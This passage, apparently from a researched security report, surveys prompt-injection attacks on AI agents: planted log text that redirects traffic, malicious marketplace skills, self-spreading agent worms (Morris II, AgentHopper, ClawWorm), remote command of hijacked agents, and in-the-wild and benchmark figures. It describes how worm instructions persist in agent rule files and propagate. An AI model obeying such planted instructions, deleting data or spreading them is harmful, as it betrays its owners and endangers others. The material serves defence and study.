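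#### Sentry's response

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June and published it on 9 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem and added a filter for the text Tenet had used, but declined to make a more fundamental fix. It called the attack "technically not defensible" and, according to VPN Central, left the problem to the companies that make the models.

Sentry has a point, because it can't require a login from every visitor whose browser crashes, and an attacker can reword any text that a filter blocks. Sentry could still have its MCP server mark which parts of a report came from outside, as OpenClaw does with some messages. The agent's owner can do more, such as requiring approval before the agent installs anything while investigating an error.

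*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes how Tenet extended the idea in August with a demonstration using Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic to websites. Cloudflare blocked a malicious request but copied the request's text into a log. When someone asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent read the planted text and changed the settings that direct the targeted company's web traffic and email, sending both to the attacker. The attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code.

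In another version, Sentry's AI, Seer, repeated the false fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then acted on it. The coding agent apparently had no way to tell that the conclusion came from an outsider's report.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, and that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet attacked in a similar way. The estimate of half seems too high, because a company that uses one of these services is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs or alerts and can take harmful actions.

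### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw's users can get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In late January 2026, criminals began uploading malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools and other useful add-ons. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) recounts that Koi Security discovered the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026). Of these, 335 included instructions to first install another program that the skill supposedly needed. The program was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs.

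Other counts are higher. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026) reports that researchers had linked 1,184 skills to 12 accounts by 5 February. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. The companies looked at different samples while people were still uploading and removing skills. One account had uploaded 677 of the 1,184, so including or excluding that account could change a count considerably.

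The 12 accounts are little help in identifying who was behind them, because ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, and one person could easily have run several accounts. VPN Central reports that many of the skills remained available after the first removals, some with thousands of downloads.

VPN Central says the skills stole data and opened backdoors, which give an attacker remote access. Theft seems to have been the main purpose, at least in Koi Security's sample, where all but six of the malicious skills installed Atomic Stealer. The stolen logins could still have let an attacker into other systems.

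A skill can also do harm without conventional malware. Unit 42 explains that its instructions can direct the agent to misuse accounts the owner has already signed in to. The poisoned skill in MITRE's catalogue was a researcher's demonstration, not part of the criminal campaign. Its text made the agent run a command that contacted the researcher's server, without needing to deceive a person as the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc did. The command was harmless, but a criminal could have used the same method to install an implant.

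Marketplaces can reduce the danger by reviewing a plugin, another kind of add-on, and locking it to the version they reviewed. In September 2026 AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how coding agents enforced that lock. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run different code on a developer's machine without the developer clicking anything. Ordinary software can do this check reliably by comparing the code with a digital fingerprint of the reviewed version, without relying on the model's judgement.

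## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

A worm needs an attacker only at the start, because each system it takes over passes it on to others. A hijacked AI agent can spread an attacker's instructions only by writing them where another agent will read and obey them, such as in an email, a code project or a group chat. The instructions must include an order to pass them on, and every copy must keep that order.

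To persist, a worm also has to save its instructions where the agent will read them again, as the attacks on OpenClaw's files did. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) consider reading the saved instructions more dangerous than saving them, because they do nothing until a model reads them.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named the worm in *Here Comes The AI Worm* after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. They tested it on an email assistant they had built themselves rather than on an existing product, because they didn't want to release a worm.

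The assistant stored incoming emails in a searchable database. When the user wrote an email, the assistant looked up related messages and gave them to the model as background. The attacker's email contained text that made the model copy all of that text into its draft and add private details from the other messages. When the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it, and the process could start again. Cohen and colleagues call Morris II "zero-click", the term Zenity used for its attack on OpenClaw.

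The researchers ran the assistant on Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it with 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the model received 20 emails as background, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and some private data. The main obstacle was getting the assistant to retrieve the worm. In a test where it retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time when the email opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% with a generic greeting.

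Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along 50 chains of 20 mailboxes. More than 90% of the copies worked until the 11th hop, but the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th. The researchers gave the model the worm email every time, so the test measured how well the text survived copying, not how far the worm would have travelled. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack with Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found that it still worked.

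A user who reads drafts before sending them could stop Morris II, since at least the stolen data is visible. The attacker also can't collect that data, because it goes to the person the user is emailing. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for long passages shared by the draft and the emails it was based on. The filter caught every copy of the worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and they did not test it against an attacker who rewrites the worm to avoid detection.

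### AgentHopper

Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, which ended Rehberger's August 2025 series on flaws in AI products, describes a worm that spread through code repositories. The worm used a single piece of text that worked on four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. Each agent had a flaw that let hidden instructions run a program on the developer's computer. The text contained separate instructions for each agent, so the attacker didn't need to know which one a developer used.

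The hijacked agent downloaded and started a conventional program, which looked for other code projects on the computer, added the text to them and uploaded the changes to GitHub. When another developer downloaded one of those projects and an agent read it, the cycle repeated. Because an ordinary program copied the text, the model could not reword it.

Rehberger does not report how many trials he ran, how often the worm succeeded or how many hops it made, so AgentHopper shows only that the design can work. He included a safety switch that required his approval before the worm changed each project. The vendors had fixed all four flaws before he published. Even without those fixes, the worm could not have uploaded its changes if the developer's keys needed a passphrase or the project required someone to review changes.

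HiddenLayer demonstrated a similar attack called CopyPasta, which spreads hidden prompts between coding agents through readable project files. Criminals have used the same channel. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that a worm put malicious changes directly into GitHub projects in June 2026.

Two of the three AI worms that Nassi and colleagues catalogue went through five of the seven stages of the promptware kill chain, the best coverage of any category. This is partly because an attack must, by definition, move between systems to count as a worm, and it usually must persist to keep moving.

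### ClawWorm

OpenClaw agents can share a group chat, where one agent may act on what another writes. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that spreads this way. In a later version of the paper, they renamed it AgentWorm and expanded the test from 180 trials to 2,250.

An infected agent welcomes a new agent and presents the attacker's instructions as routine setup steps. If the new agent adds them to AGENTS.md, its file of operating rules, OpenClaw loads them at the start of every session. Some steps carry out the attacker's task, and others tell the agent to pass the instructions on in its chats. It can send them as a message, link to a web page that contains them or recommend a malicious skill.

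The researchers ran several separate copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected by a simulated chat service. They infected the first agent themselves, and any further infections had to come from infected agents. An infected agent could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the attacker's task after a restart and passed the instructions on.

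The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% against Kimi-K2.5 to 84% against MiniMax-M2.5. Retrying raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three. Malicious skills succeeded in 82% of trials, direct messages in 55% and web pages in 51%.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. On average, the worm survived 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through messages. Skills and web pages delivered the same text each time, but agents reworded messages as they passed them on, and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. Because the test stopped at five hops, it can't show how far the worm would have spread through skills and web pages.

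#### What stopped it

Limiting the agent to a few harmless commands blocked the attacker's task but did not stop the worm from spreading. Agents still saved the worm's instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, because OpenClaw has a separate tool for editing files. An owner might see no sign of trouble while the agent kept infecting others, and Zhang and colleagues compare such agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms.

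OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes the agent made to AGENTS.md disappeared at the end of the session. But none of the 82 usable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub turned the sandbox on. Most were templates and backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical, so the true share of sandboxed agents could be higher.

Written warnings helped less. The strongest warning told agents not to change their own files on outsiders' orders, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. Some agents read both the warning and the worm's instructions and followed the worm's, which were more specific.

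### Worms that work by persuasion

A warning worked much better in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, all connected to Anthropic, used an AI model to write and repeatedly improve texts meant to persuade agents to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then spread it. Agents modelled on OpenClaw exchanged messages in pairs and then lost their conversation history, keeping only what they had written to their files.

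All four actions tested spread from agent to agent, including deleting the user's files and installing software from an unknown source. The infection rate stayed roughly constant from hop to hop because the most successful texts included instructions to copy them word for word. Agents that saved the text in SOUL.md, which loads automatically, infected the next agent 55% of the time. Those that saved it in another file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up after waking.

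Adding one paragraph about self-spreading ideas to SOUL.md stopped these actions from spreading. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts written to get past the warning, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested their warnings on four other models. The wording may also explain part of the difference. The successful warning told agents to refuse any request to do something and pass it on, and every worm of this kind has to include such a request.

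### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The same calculation works for agents. If each hijacked agent reaches 10 others and takes over 8% of them, the reproduction number is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. An outbreak that starts with 100 agents adds 80 in the first round, 64 in the second and about 51 in the third, and dies out after reaching roughly 500 in total. If each hijacked agent takes over 15% instead, the reproduction number is 1.5, and the same 100 agents add 150 in the first round, 225 in the second and about 5,800 in the tenth.

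A small outbreak can also die out by chance, because the first few agents may happen to infect no others. Even with a reproduction number of 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one agent has about a 37% chance of dying out.

This simple version assumes that every infected agent reaches the same number of new agents, that those agents are all equally easy to infect, and that the instructions don't become less effective as they spread. It also assumes that each agent spreads the worm for only one round and that there are always more agents to infect. In reality, agents tend to contact the same people and agents repeatedly, which slows an outbreak. But an infected agent that nobody cleans up can keep spreading the worm for many rounds.

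Published tests can supply the success rate. Dividing 1 by that rate gives the number of new contacts above which the outbreak grows.

| Test | Success rate | Outbreak grows above |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II, per email written (Cohen and colleagues) | About 20% | 5 contacts |
| ClawWorm on Kimi-K2.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 40% | 2.5 contacts |
| Agents infected through SOUL.md (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 55% | 1.8 contacts |
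| ClawWorm, average of five models (Zhang and colleagues) | 63% | 1.6 contacts |
| ClawWorm on MiniMax-M2.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 84% | 1.2 contacts |

The ClawWorm rates are too low as a measure of how often the worm spreads, because they leave out agents that pass it on without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi-K2.5 passed on the worm's instructions in 55% of trials and MiniMax-M2.5 in 95%.

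Nobody appears to have measured how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent contacts. Zhang and colleagues assume five per round, which gives reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2. They call this conservative, but give no data to support it. In their model of 40,000 agents, 37–58% stayed infected when owners cleaned up half of all infections every round. That result also assumes five contacts per round, and that every agent is as vulnerable as those in the laboratory.

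But the best evidence from a real network suggests that these attacks spread poorly. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of posts up to mid-March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts that tried to start something like a worm, but no clear case of one spreading from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and copy the invitation into all their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, wrote most of the posts. Some other agents joined in, but activity stopped soon after those seven accounts stopped posting. The reproduction number was therefore probably well below 1, although these attempts were crude and the search could have missed subtler ones.

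The researchers also built their own version of Moltbook but could not produce a worm that spread through posts alone. A public post can reach far more agents than a private message, but agents trusted posts less, and other posts competed for their attention. However, a worm spread moderately well among agents running Gemini 3 Flash when the post persuaded them to run a script that overwrote SOUL.md.

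### Whether differences between agents would stop a worm

A worm that works on one agent may fail on another that runs a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote, removed them from its own files and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. More capable models generally resisted better, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

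How well these attacks spread also depends on the agent's software and workload. When Zhang and colleagues tried to infect Hermes Agent, an independent alternative to OpenClaw, its scanner blocked their original malicious skills every time. After they rewrote the skills to get past the scanner, 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for attacks through skills on OpenClaw with the same model. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected agents with coding work to do often failed to pass the text on.

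However, agents from different developers tend to have similar designs. Hermes also has files called SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, can take skills from OpenClaw's marketplace and includes a tool for importing an OpenClaw setup. Zha and Wang examined three agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. They found 31 places where an agent could save text that the software would later feed back to the model. The most effective were files the software checks on a schedule, like OpenClaw's heartbeat file. Their worm spread between frameworks for three hops without being adapted to each framework. They wrote its text to survive summarising and rewording, which had weakened ClawWorm's messages. They give no success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably the worm spread.

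Differences between agents would probably slow a worm considerably, but they can't be relied on to stop it, because a worm can fail on most agents and still grow. Suppose an infected agent reaches five others, and the worm succeeds 63% of the time against those with a vulnerable model and default settings. The reproduction number, which is the average number of agents each infected agent goes on to infect, is about 0.8 if a quarter of the five have that model and those settings, so the worm dies out, but about 1.6 if half do, so it grows. A company that gives all its staff the same agent with the same settings could therefore have an outbreak even if the worm would die out among the public.

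The worm that Guan and colleagues built avoids this problem because it doesn't have to persuade an agent. It runs on a freely available model and reached up to seven generations of copies in a test network.

An attacker may also have little reason to build a worm. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in many teams of coding agents, taking over one agent already gives the attacker the computer that all the agents share. On a social network, an attacker can flood the site with posts instead. The researchers think worms would be more useful in a company where outsiders can contact only a few agents, and the agents with valuable permissions are several steps away from those.

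### Agent Commander

In March 2026 Rehberger demonstrated a way to control many hijacked agents without a worm. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a central server that lets an attacker give the agents orders in plain language. Rehberger hijacked three kinds of agent with instructions hidden in a document (Kimi Claw), an email (OpenClaw) and a web page (NanoClaw). The agents then contacted the server regularly for new tasks, which OpenClaw did through its heartbeat file.

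None of these agents infected another. The attacker has to get hidden instructions to each one separately, so the reproduction number is zero, however many agents report to the server. Agent Commander resembles a botnet, a group of compromised computers that one attacker controls, but it needs no conventional malware on them. Rehberger got an OpenClaw agent to send him a screenshot of its owner's inbox. He suggests an attacker could also ask agents to look for new flaws and move through a company's network, but he did not demonstrate this.

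Central control lets the attacker change the instructions at any time and receive the results, neither of which was possible with Morris II. It also gives defenders a single server to block, whereas a worm like ClawWorm can keep spreading through messages after the attacker is no longer involved.

Some of the hijacked agents carried out only part of their orders, one eventually ignored them altogether, and another noticed the planted instructions while summarising its daily notes. Rehberger doesn't say how many agents he tested or give a success rate. He found Claude Opus 4.6 better than other models at catching the attacks, but he could still find reliable ways past it. Owners often run the heartbeat on a cheaper model, which makes it easier for the attacker to keep control. Rehberger recommends saving money by running the heartbeat less often instead.

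## How often this has happened outside demonstrations

Researchers staged most of the well-known takeovers of AI agents, usually on their own computers and accounts. Nobody appears to keep a running count of takeovers outside these demonstrations. The closest substitute is a review by Nassi and colleagues, which applies their promptware kill chain to 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026.

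| Period | Cases | With lateral movement | With four or more of the seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 8 (38%) | 15 (71%) |

Of the 21 most recent cases in Nassi and colleagues' figures, 13 had no lateral movement. Their conclusion that lateral movement has become a standard component of these attacks is too strong even on these figures.

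Only two of the 36 attacks in the review kept command and control (C2) inside the model's own instructions. In the October 2024 demonstration, planted memories made ChatGPT fetch orders from GitHub. In Reprompt, from January 2026, a link made Microsoft's Copilot assistant repeatedly fetch new instructions from the attacker's server during a session. Several other attacks ran C2 through an implant such as Sliver. The count of two is out of date because the review ended just before HiddenLayer and Rehberger showed C2 through OpenClaw's heartbeat file, but those were also demonstrations.

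### How far to trust the figures

Nassi and colleagues picked prominent cases, so the percentages describe well-known attacks and aren't rates for attacks in general. A few researchers also produced much of the list, including Rehberger, whose work accounts for 12 of the 36 entries. Eight of the 21 most recent entries date from August 2025, the month of his daily series and of the Black Hat conference. Of the eleven cases with lateral movement, three are Rehberger's and three come from Nassi's research group. The increase over time partly reflects what these researchers chose to look for.

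It also depends on how the reviewers labelled each case. They list two web-page attacks by Rehberger on Claude Computer Use, one from 2024 and one from 2025. Both ended with the attacker's code running on the machine, but their table records lateral movement only for the 2025 attack. If they had labelled two of the eight recent cases differently, the share would be 29%, about the same as in 2024.

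The totals for longer attacks are inconsistent too. The abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, the introduction at least 15, and the summary table 22, which matches a count of the individual entries. The introduction's 15 matches the number from 2025 and January 2026 alone, so it may be a subtotal mistaken for the total. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but 22 is the best figure to quote from the review.

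The more serious limitation is that almost all of the 36 are demonstrations or flaws that researchers reported to vendors. The main exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone used messages to get it to transfer $47,000. Nassi and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware, but the money was the prize in a public contest to make the agent release it.

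### Whether the eleven cases reached another machine

Nassi and colleagues use "lateral movement" more broadly than MITRE does. The labels in their table help identify the attacks that took control of another computer.

| Cases | What the attack crossed | Control of another computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II, ZombieAgent | From one user's assistant to another's, by email | No, only text in the other person's assistant |
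| AgentHopper | From one developer's code project to the next developer's agent | Yes, by design |
| GitHub Copilot backdoor | Into a software project that other people may use | Possible later, if someone runs the altered software |
| Prompt Infection | Between agents in one team | No |
| AgentFlayer | From a Jira ticket to the coding agent Cursor | No, though it stole credentials that might allow it |
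| IdentityMesh | From a GitHub issue to Gmail, through an AI browser | No |
| APwT, Google calendar invitation, Devin's public address, Claude Computer Use | To other tools or applications the agent could already use | No, though the calendar attack operated household devices |

Of the eleven, only AgentHopper was built to run an attacker's program on another person's computer. A strict count therefore includes at most one of them, and none if the computer must belong to a real victim.

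ZombieAgent was a modest event with an alarming description. The security company Radware found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT leak data, store the attacker's orders in its memory and spread the attack through the victim's mailbox. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, and mentions no victims. The review lists the attack under January 2026, when it no longer worked.

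### Hidden instructions on public web pages

To find out what attackers do in practice, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of the text, and had people check the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

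Google described the genuine injections in April 2026, and most were unimpressive. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants, such as an order to change their tone. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete everything on the user's computer. Google thought most came from individuals running experiments or pranks. It saw little use of the stronger methods researchers had published in 2025.

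The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also measures attempts rather than harm. A planted instruction does harm only if an agent reads the page, the model follows it and the agent has the right tool, and a web archive can't show whether any of that happened. The figure may also miss attacks, because the archive leaves out most social media, and an attacker targeting a particular company's agent would probably send an email or a document, which the archive wouldn't include.

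Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, uses the security company's own monitoring data. Its main example is a scam page selling "military glasses", with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advertising checker to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real case of its kind and says that injection through web pages is "no longer merely theoretical". But it says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an advertising checker in use, so criminals may be trying something that doesn't yet work.

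Unit 42 describes twelve more cases. Four tried to make an agent spend money, in one case $5,000 through PayPal, and two tried to destroy data. Another tried to make an AI recruiter rate the site's owner as extremely qualified. Across all the injections the company detected, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). More than a third of the instructions were visible on the page.

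Unit 42 rates an injection's severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. A one-line comment telling any agent that reads it to delete its database therefore counts as critical, however unlikely an agent is to obey. This is a reasonable way to sort threats, but readers can easily mistake a chart of "critical" detections for a chart of damage done.

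Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found similar attempts at payment fraud. One page contained full instructions for a PayPal payment, and another steered agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Unit 42 also describes a page of each type, so the two companies may have found some of the same pages. Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several websites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments.

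So far the web studies have found mostly attempted fraud and vandalism, and almost no evidence of attempts to use an agent to get into other systems. None of Unit 42's twelve cases involved an attempt to install an implant, change an agent's memory or get into another device, and none of Google's categories covers those aims. Attackers who want a foothold may have good reason to keep their attempts off public pages, where a search like Google's could find them.

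### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for writing these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. The calendar attack resembles one that Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated on Gemini a year earlier. In Proofpoint's test, the invitation appeared on the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and it contained an instruction for the agent to delete the evidence afterwards.

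Proofpoint's samples all try to steal information, such as spreadsheets, financial data or saved passwords. They vary in quality, and one tool puts its instructions in a part of the PDF that Proofpoint says an agent might not read. Sellers may be offering these tools before their customers are using them, and many products advertised on criminal forums don't work as promised.

Proofpoint saw the tools and the advertisements but reports no victims. It says most published work on prompt injection still comes from researchers, and that it has not seen hidden text in emails used regularly or on a large scale. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the tools in August but drew on Proofpoint's research, so it isn't an independent observation of them.

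### What investigators found after real break-ins

Companies that investigate intrusions provide better evidence. Mandiant's 2026 report, as Help Net Security summarises it, describes supply chain attacks that Mandiant responded to in March 2026 and links them to a group called TeamPCP. The group stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services. Its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners.

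This is one of the few reports of prompt injection in confirmed break-ins. It shows that a capable criminal group considered the technique worth using. It's unclear from the summary how many victims there were, how often the injections worked or whether the group could have got in without them. An attacker might use injection only to make a security scanner overlook malicious code, which would help the intrusion without giving the attacker control of the scanner.

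According to the same report, in February VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found OpenClaw skills that contained infostealers, backdoors and remote access tools. These were real criminal products, and a remote access tool can give an attacker a foothold. However, finding these skills in a marketplace doesn't show that anyone ran them, or that an attacker moved from one computer to another.

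Other events in Mandiant's report belong in different categories. Its testers stole a client's internal code as part of a commissioned exercise. In another case, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, with no attacker involved. Someone tallying "AI agent incidents" could easily count all of these together.

Among the cases involving software developers, the s1ngularity attack was real, but its malware was already on the victims' computers when it prompted their agents. AgentJacking reached agents at more than 100 organisations, but researchers carried it out. The intrusion at Cline is still the strongest real example of hidden text leading to further access, although the evidence for that link is circumstantial.

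The tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet aren't incidents, because an exposed panel is only an opportunity for an attacker.

### The autumn 2026 rise in AI-driven attacks

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers got into some organisations' systems and disrupted their work. They used autonomous versions of penetration-testing tools, which security staff normally use to check their own defences. The tools, some of which are free to download, look for systems that are reachable from the internet, then try weak passwords or misuse the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

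The attackers used their own agents rather than hijacking someone else's. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that they combined the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, though the weaknesses were not new.

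A company can respond to that rise by closing exposed services and replacing weak passwords, but neither step would stop its own assistant from following malicious instructions planted in a document. An attacker could combine the two methods by using a hijacked assistant to install an implant on a machine, then using an autonomous tool to explore the network from there. Nothing in the NCSC's statement suggests that this had happened.

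The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is evidence that agents can move through real infrastructure. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) compares the tactics used in that breach with those of OpenAI agents that later flooded a small German wiki with edits.

Researchers also kept finding ways to hijack other people's agents that autumn. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs got Manus to run code hidden in an email. Manus had recognised plainer versions as malicious, but it decoded and ran a heavily disguised one before warning its owner. The code was a harmless test that ran in the vendor's environment, and the flaw no longer exists. This was a demonstration, although it appeared in the same season as the real attacks.

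### Mostly theoretical, or mostly unnoticed

Some analysts who track criminals think attacks through hijacked agents are still rare. Proofpoint thinks this is because criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well. Google says injection used to be difficult, and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's orders. The figures for ordinary intrusions fit this view. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a flaw in a remote access service.

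Neither Proofpoint nor Google expects this to last. Both say agents are becoming more valuable targets as they gain abilities and permissions. A survey by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar cites, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC had already judged in May 2025 that direct and indirect prompt injection could give attackers access to wider systems. That judgement did not include a count of how often anyone had used these techniques.

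The opposing argument is that such attacks happen but are recorded as something else. Under the NCSC's four categories, if an assistant reads a malicious email and forwards confidential files, an investigator might reasonably record phishing or misuse of a valid account. If the assistant installs an implant, the investigator finds ordinary malware and may never learn that an agent downloaded it unless the agent's log has survived. Hijacked agents could therefore account for more than the 12% of incidents that fall outside the four categories.

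An attacker can also remove much of the evidence, as the seller of the calendar tool evidently understood. The intruder at Cline deleted the bug report, which survived only in a public archive, and a company's private mailbox has no such archive. Cline also did not learn that its publishing token was still exposed until someone used it to release software to the public. An intruder who had released nothing would have left little more than some failed overnight jobs.

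This argument explains why the true number could be higher than the published one, but not how much higher, and evidence would also be lacking if the attacks weren't happening. It is more convincing for small attacks, since a single misled session that leaks a few files could easily go unnoticed. An attacker who moves from machine to machine leaves logins, new programs and unusual connections, and security teams have been looking for those for decades. If many intruders were getting into company networks through assistants, investigators such as Mandiant would probably have traced more of them back to an agent by now.

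Small thefts and frauds through hijacked agents are probably undercounted, while intrusions that spread to other machines are probably still uncommon. The confirmed cases come mainly from software development, where agents can run commands, strangers can submit text, and public records help outsiders reconstruct what happened. Those records may make developers look more exposed relative to everyone else than they are.

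## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

The newest models ignore most hidden instructions, but attacks still succeed often enough that owners have to plan for them. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can access.

### How often current models follow hidden instructions

The security company Gray Swan maintains a test of about 1,800 injections from its public hacking competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. They cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 attempts.

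PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and ranks the models differently.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 1.0% (version 5.1) | 10.0% (version 5.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |

On PromptArmor's test, Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4%. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable did better, but an owner who picks a model that does badly on this test clearly takes a much larger risk.

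Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a Gray Swan rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. By September, Anthropic's report included 670 more attacks, and the model's Gray Swan rate was 4.8%. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of a different set of 110 browser scenarios when its safeguards were off. None succeeded in auto mode, which checks the incoming text and the agent's actions.

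An adaptive attacker, which keeps rewriting its text until an attack works, does much better. Gray Swan trained one on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 with filters for injected text turned on, 12.8% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since a real attacker can't usually practise on the victim's exact set-up.

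In the version of this test without filters, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard against hacking passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of all the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but its users' requests can still be passed to the older model.

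OpenAI's own test uses GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to write prompt injections. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, so Astra's high score partly reflects training against the same attacker.

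### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

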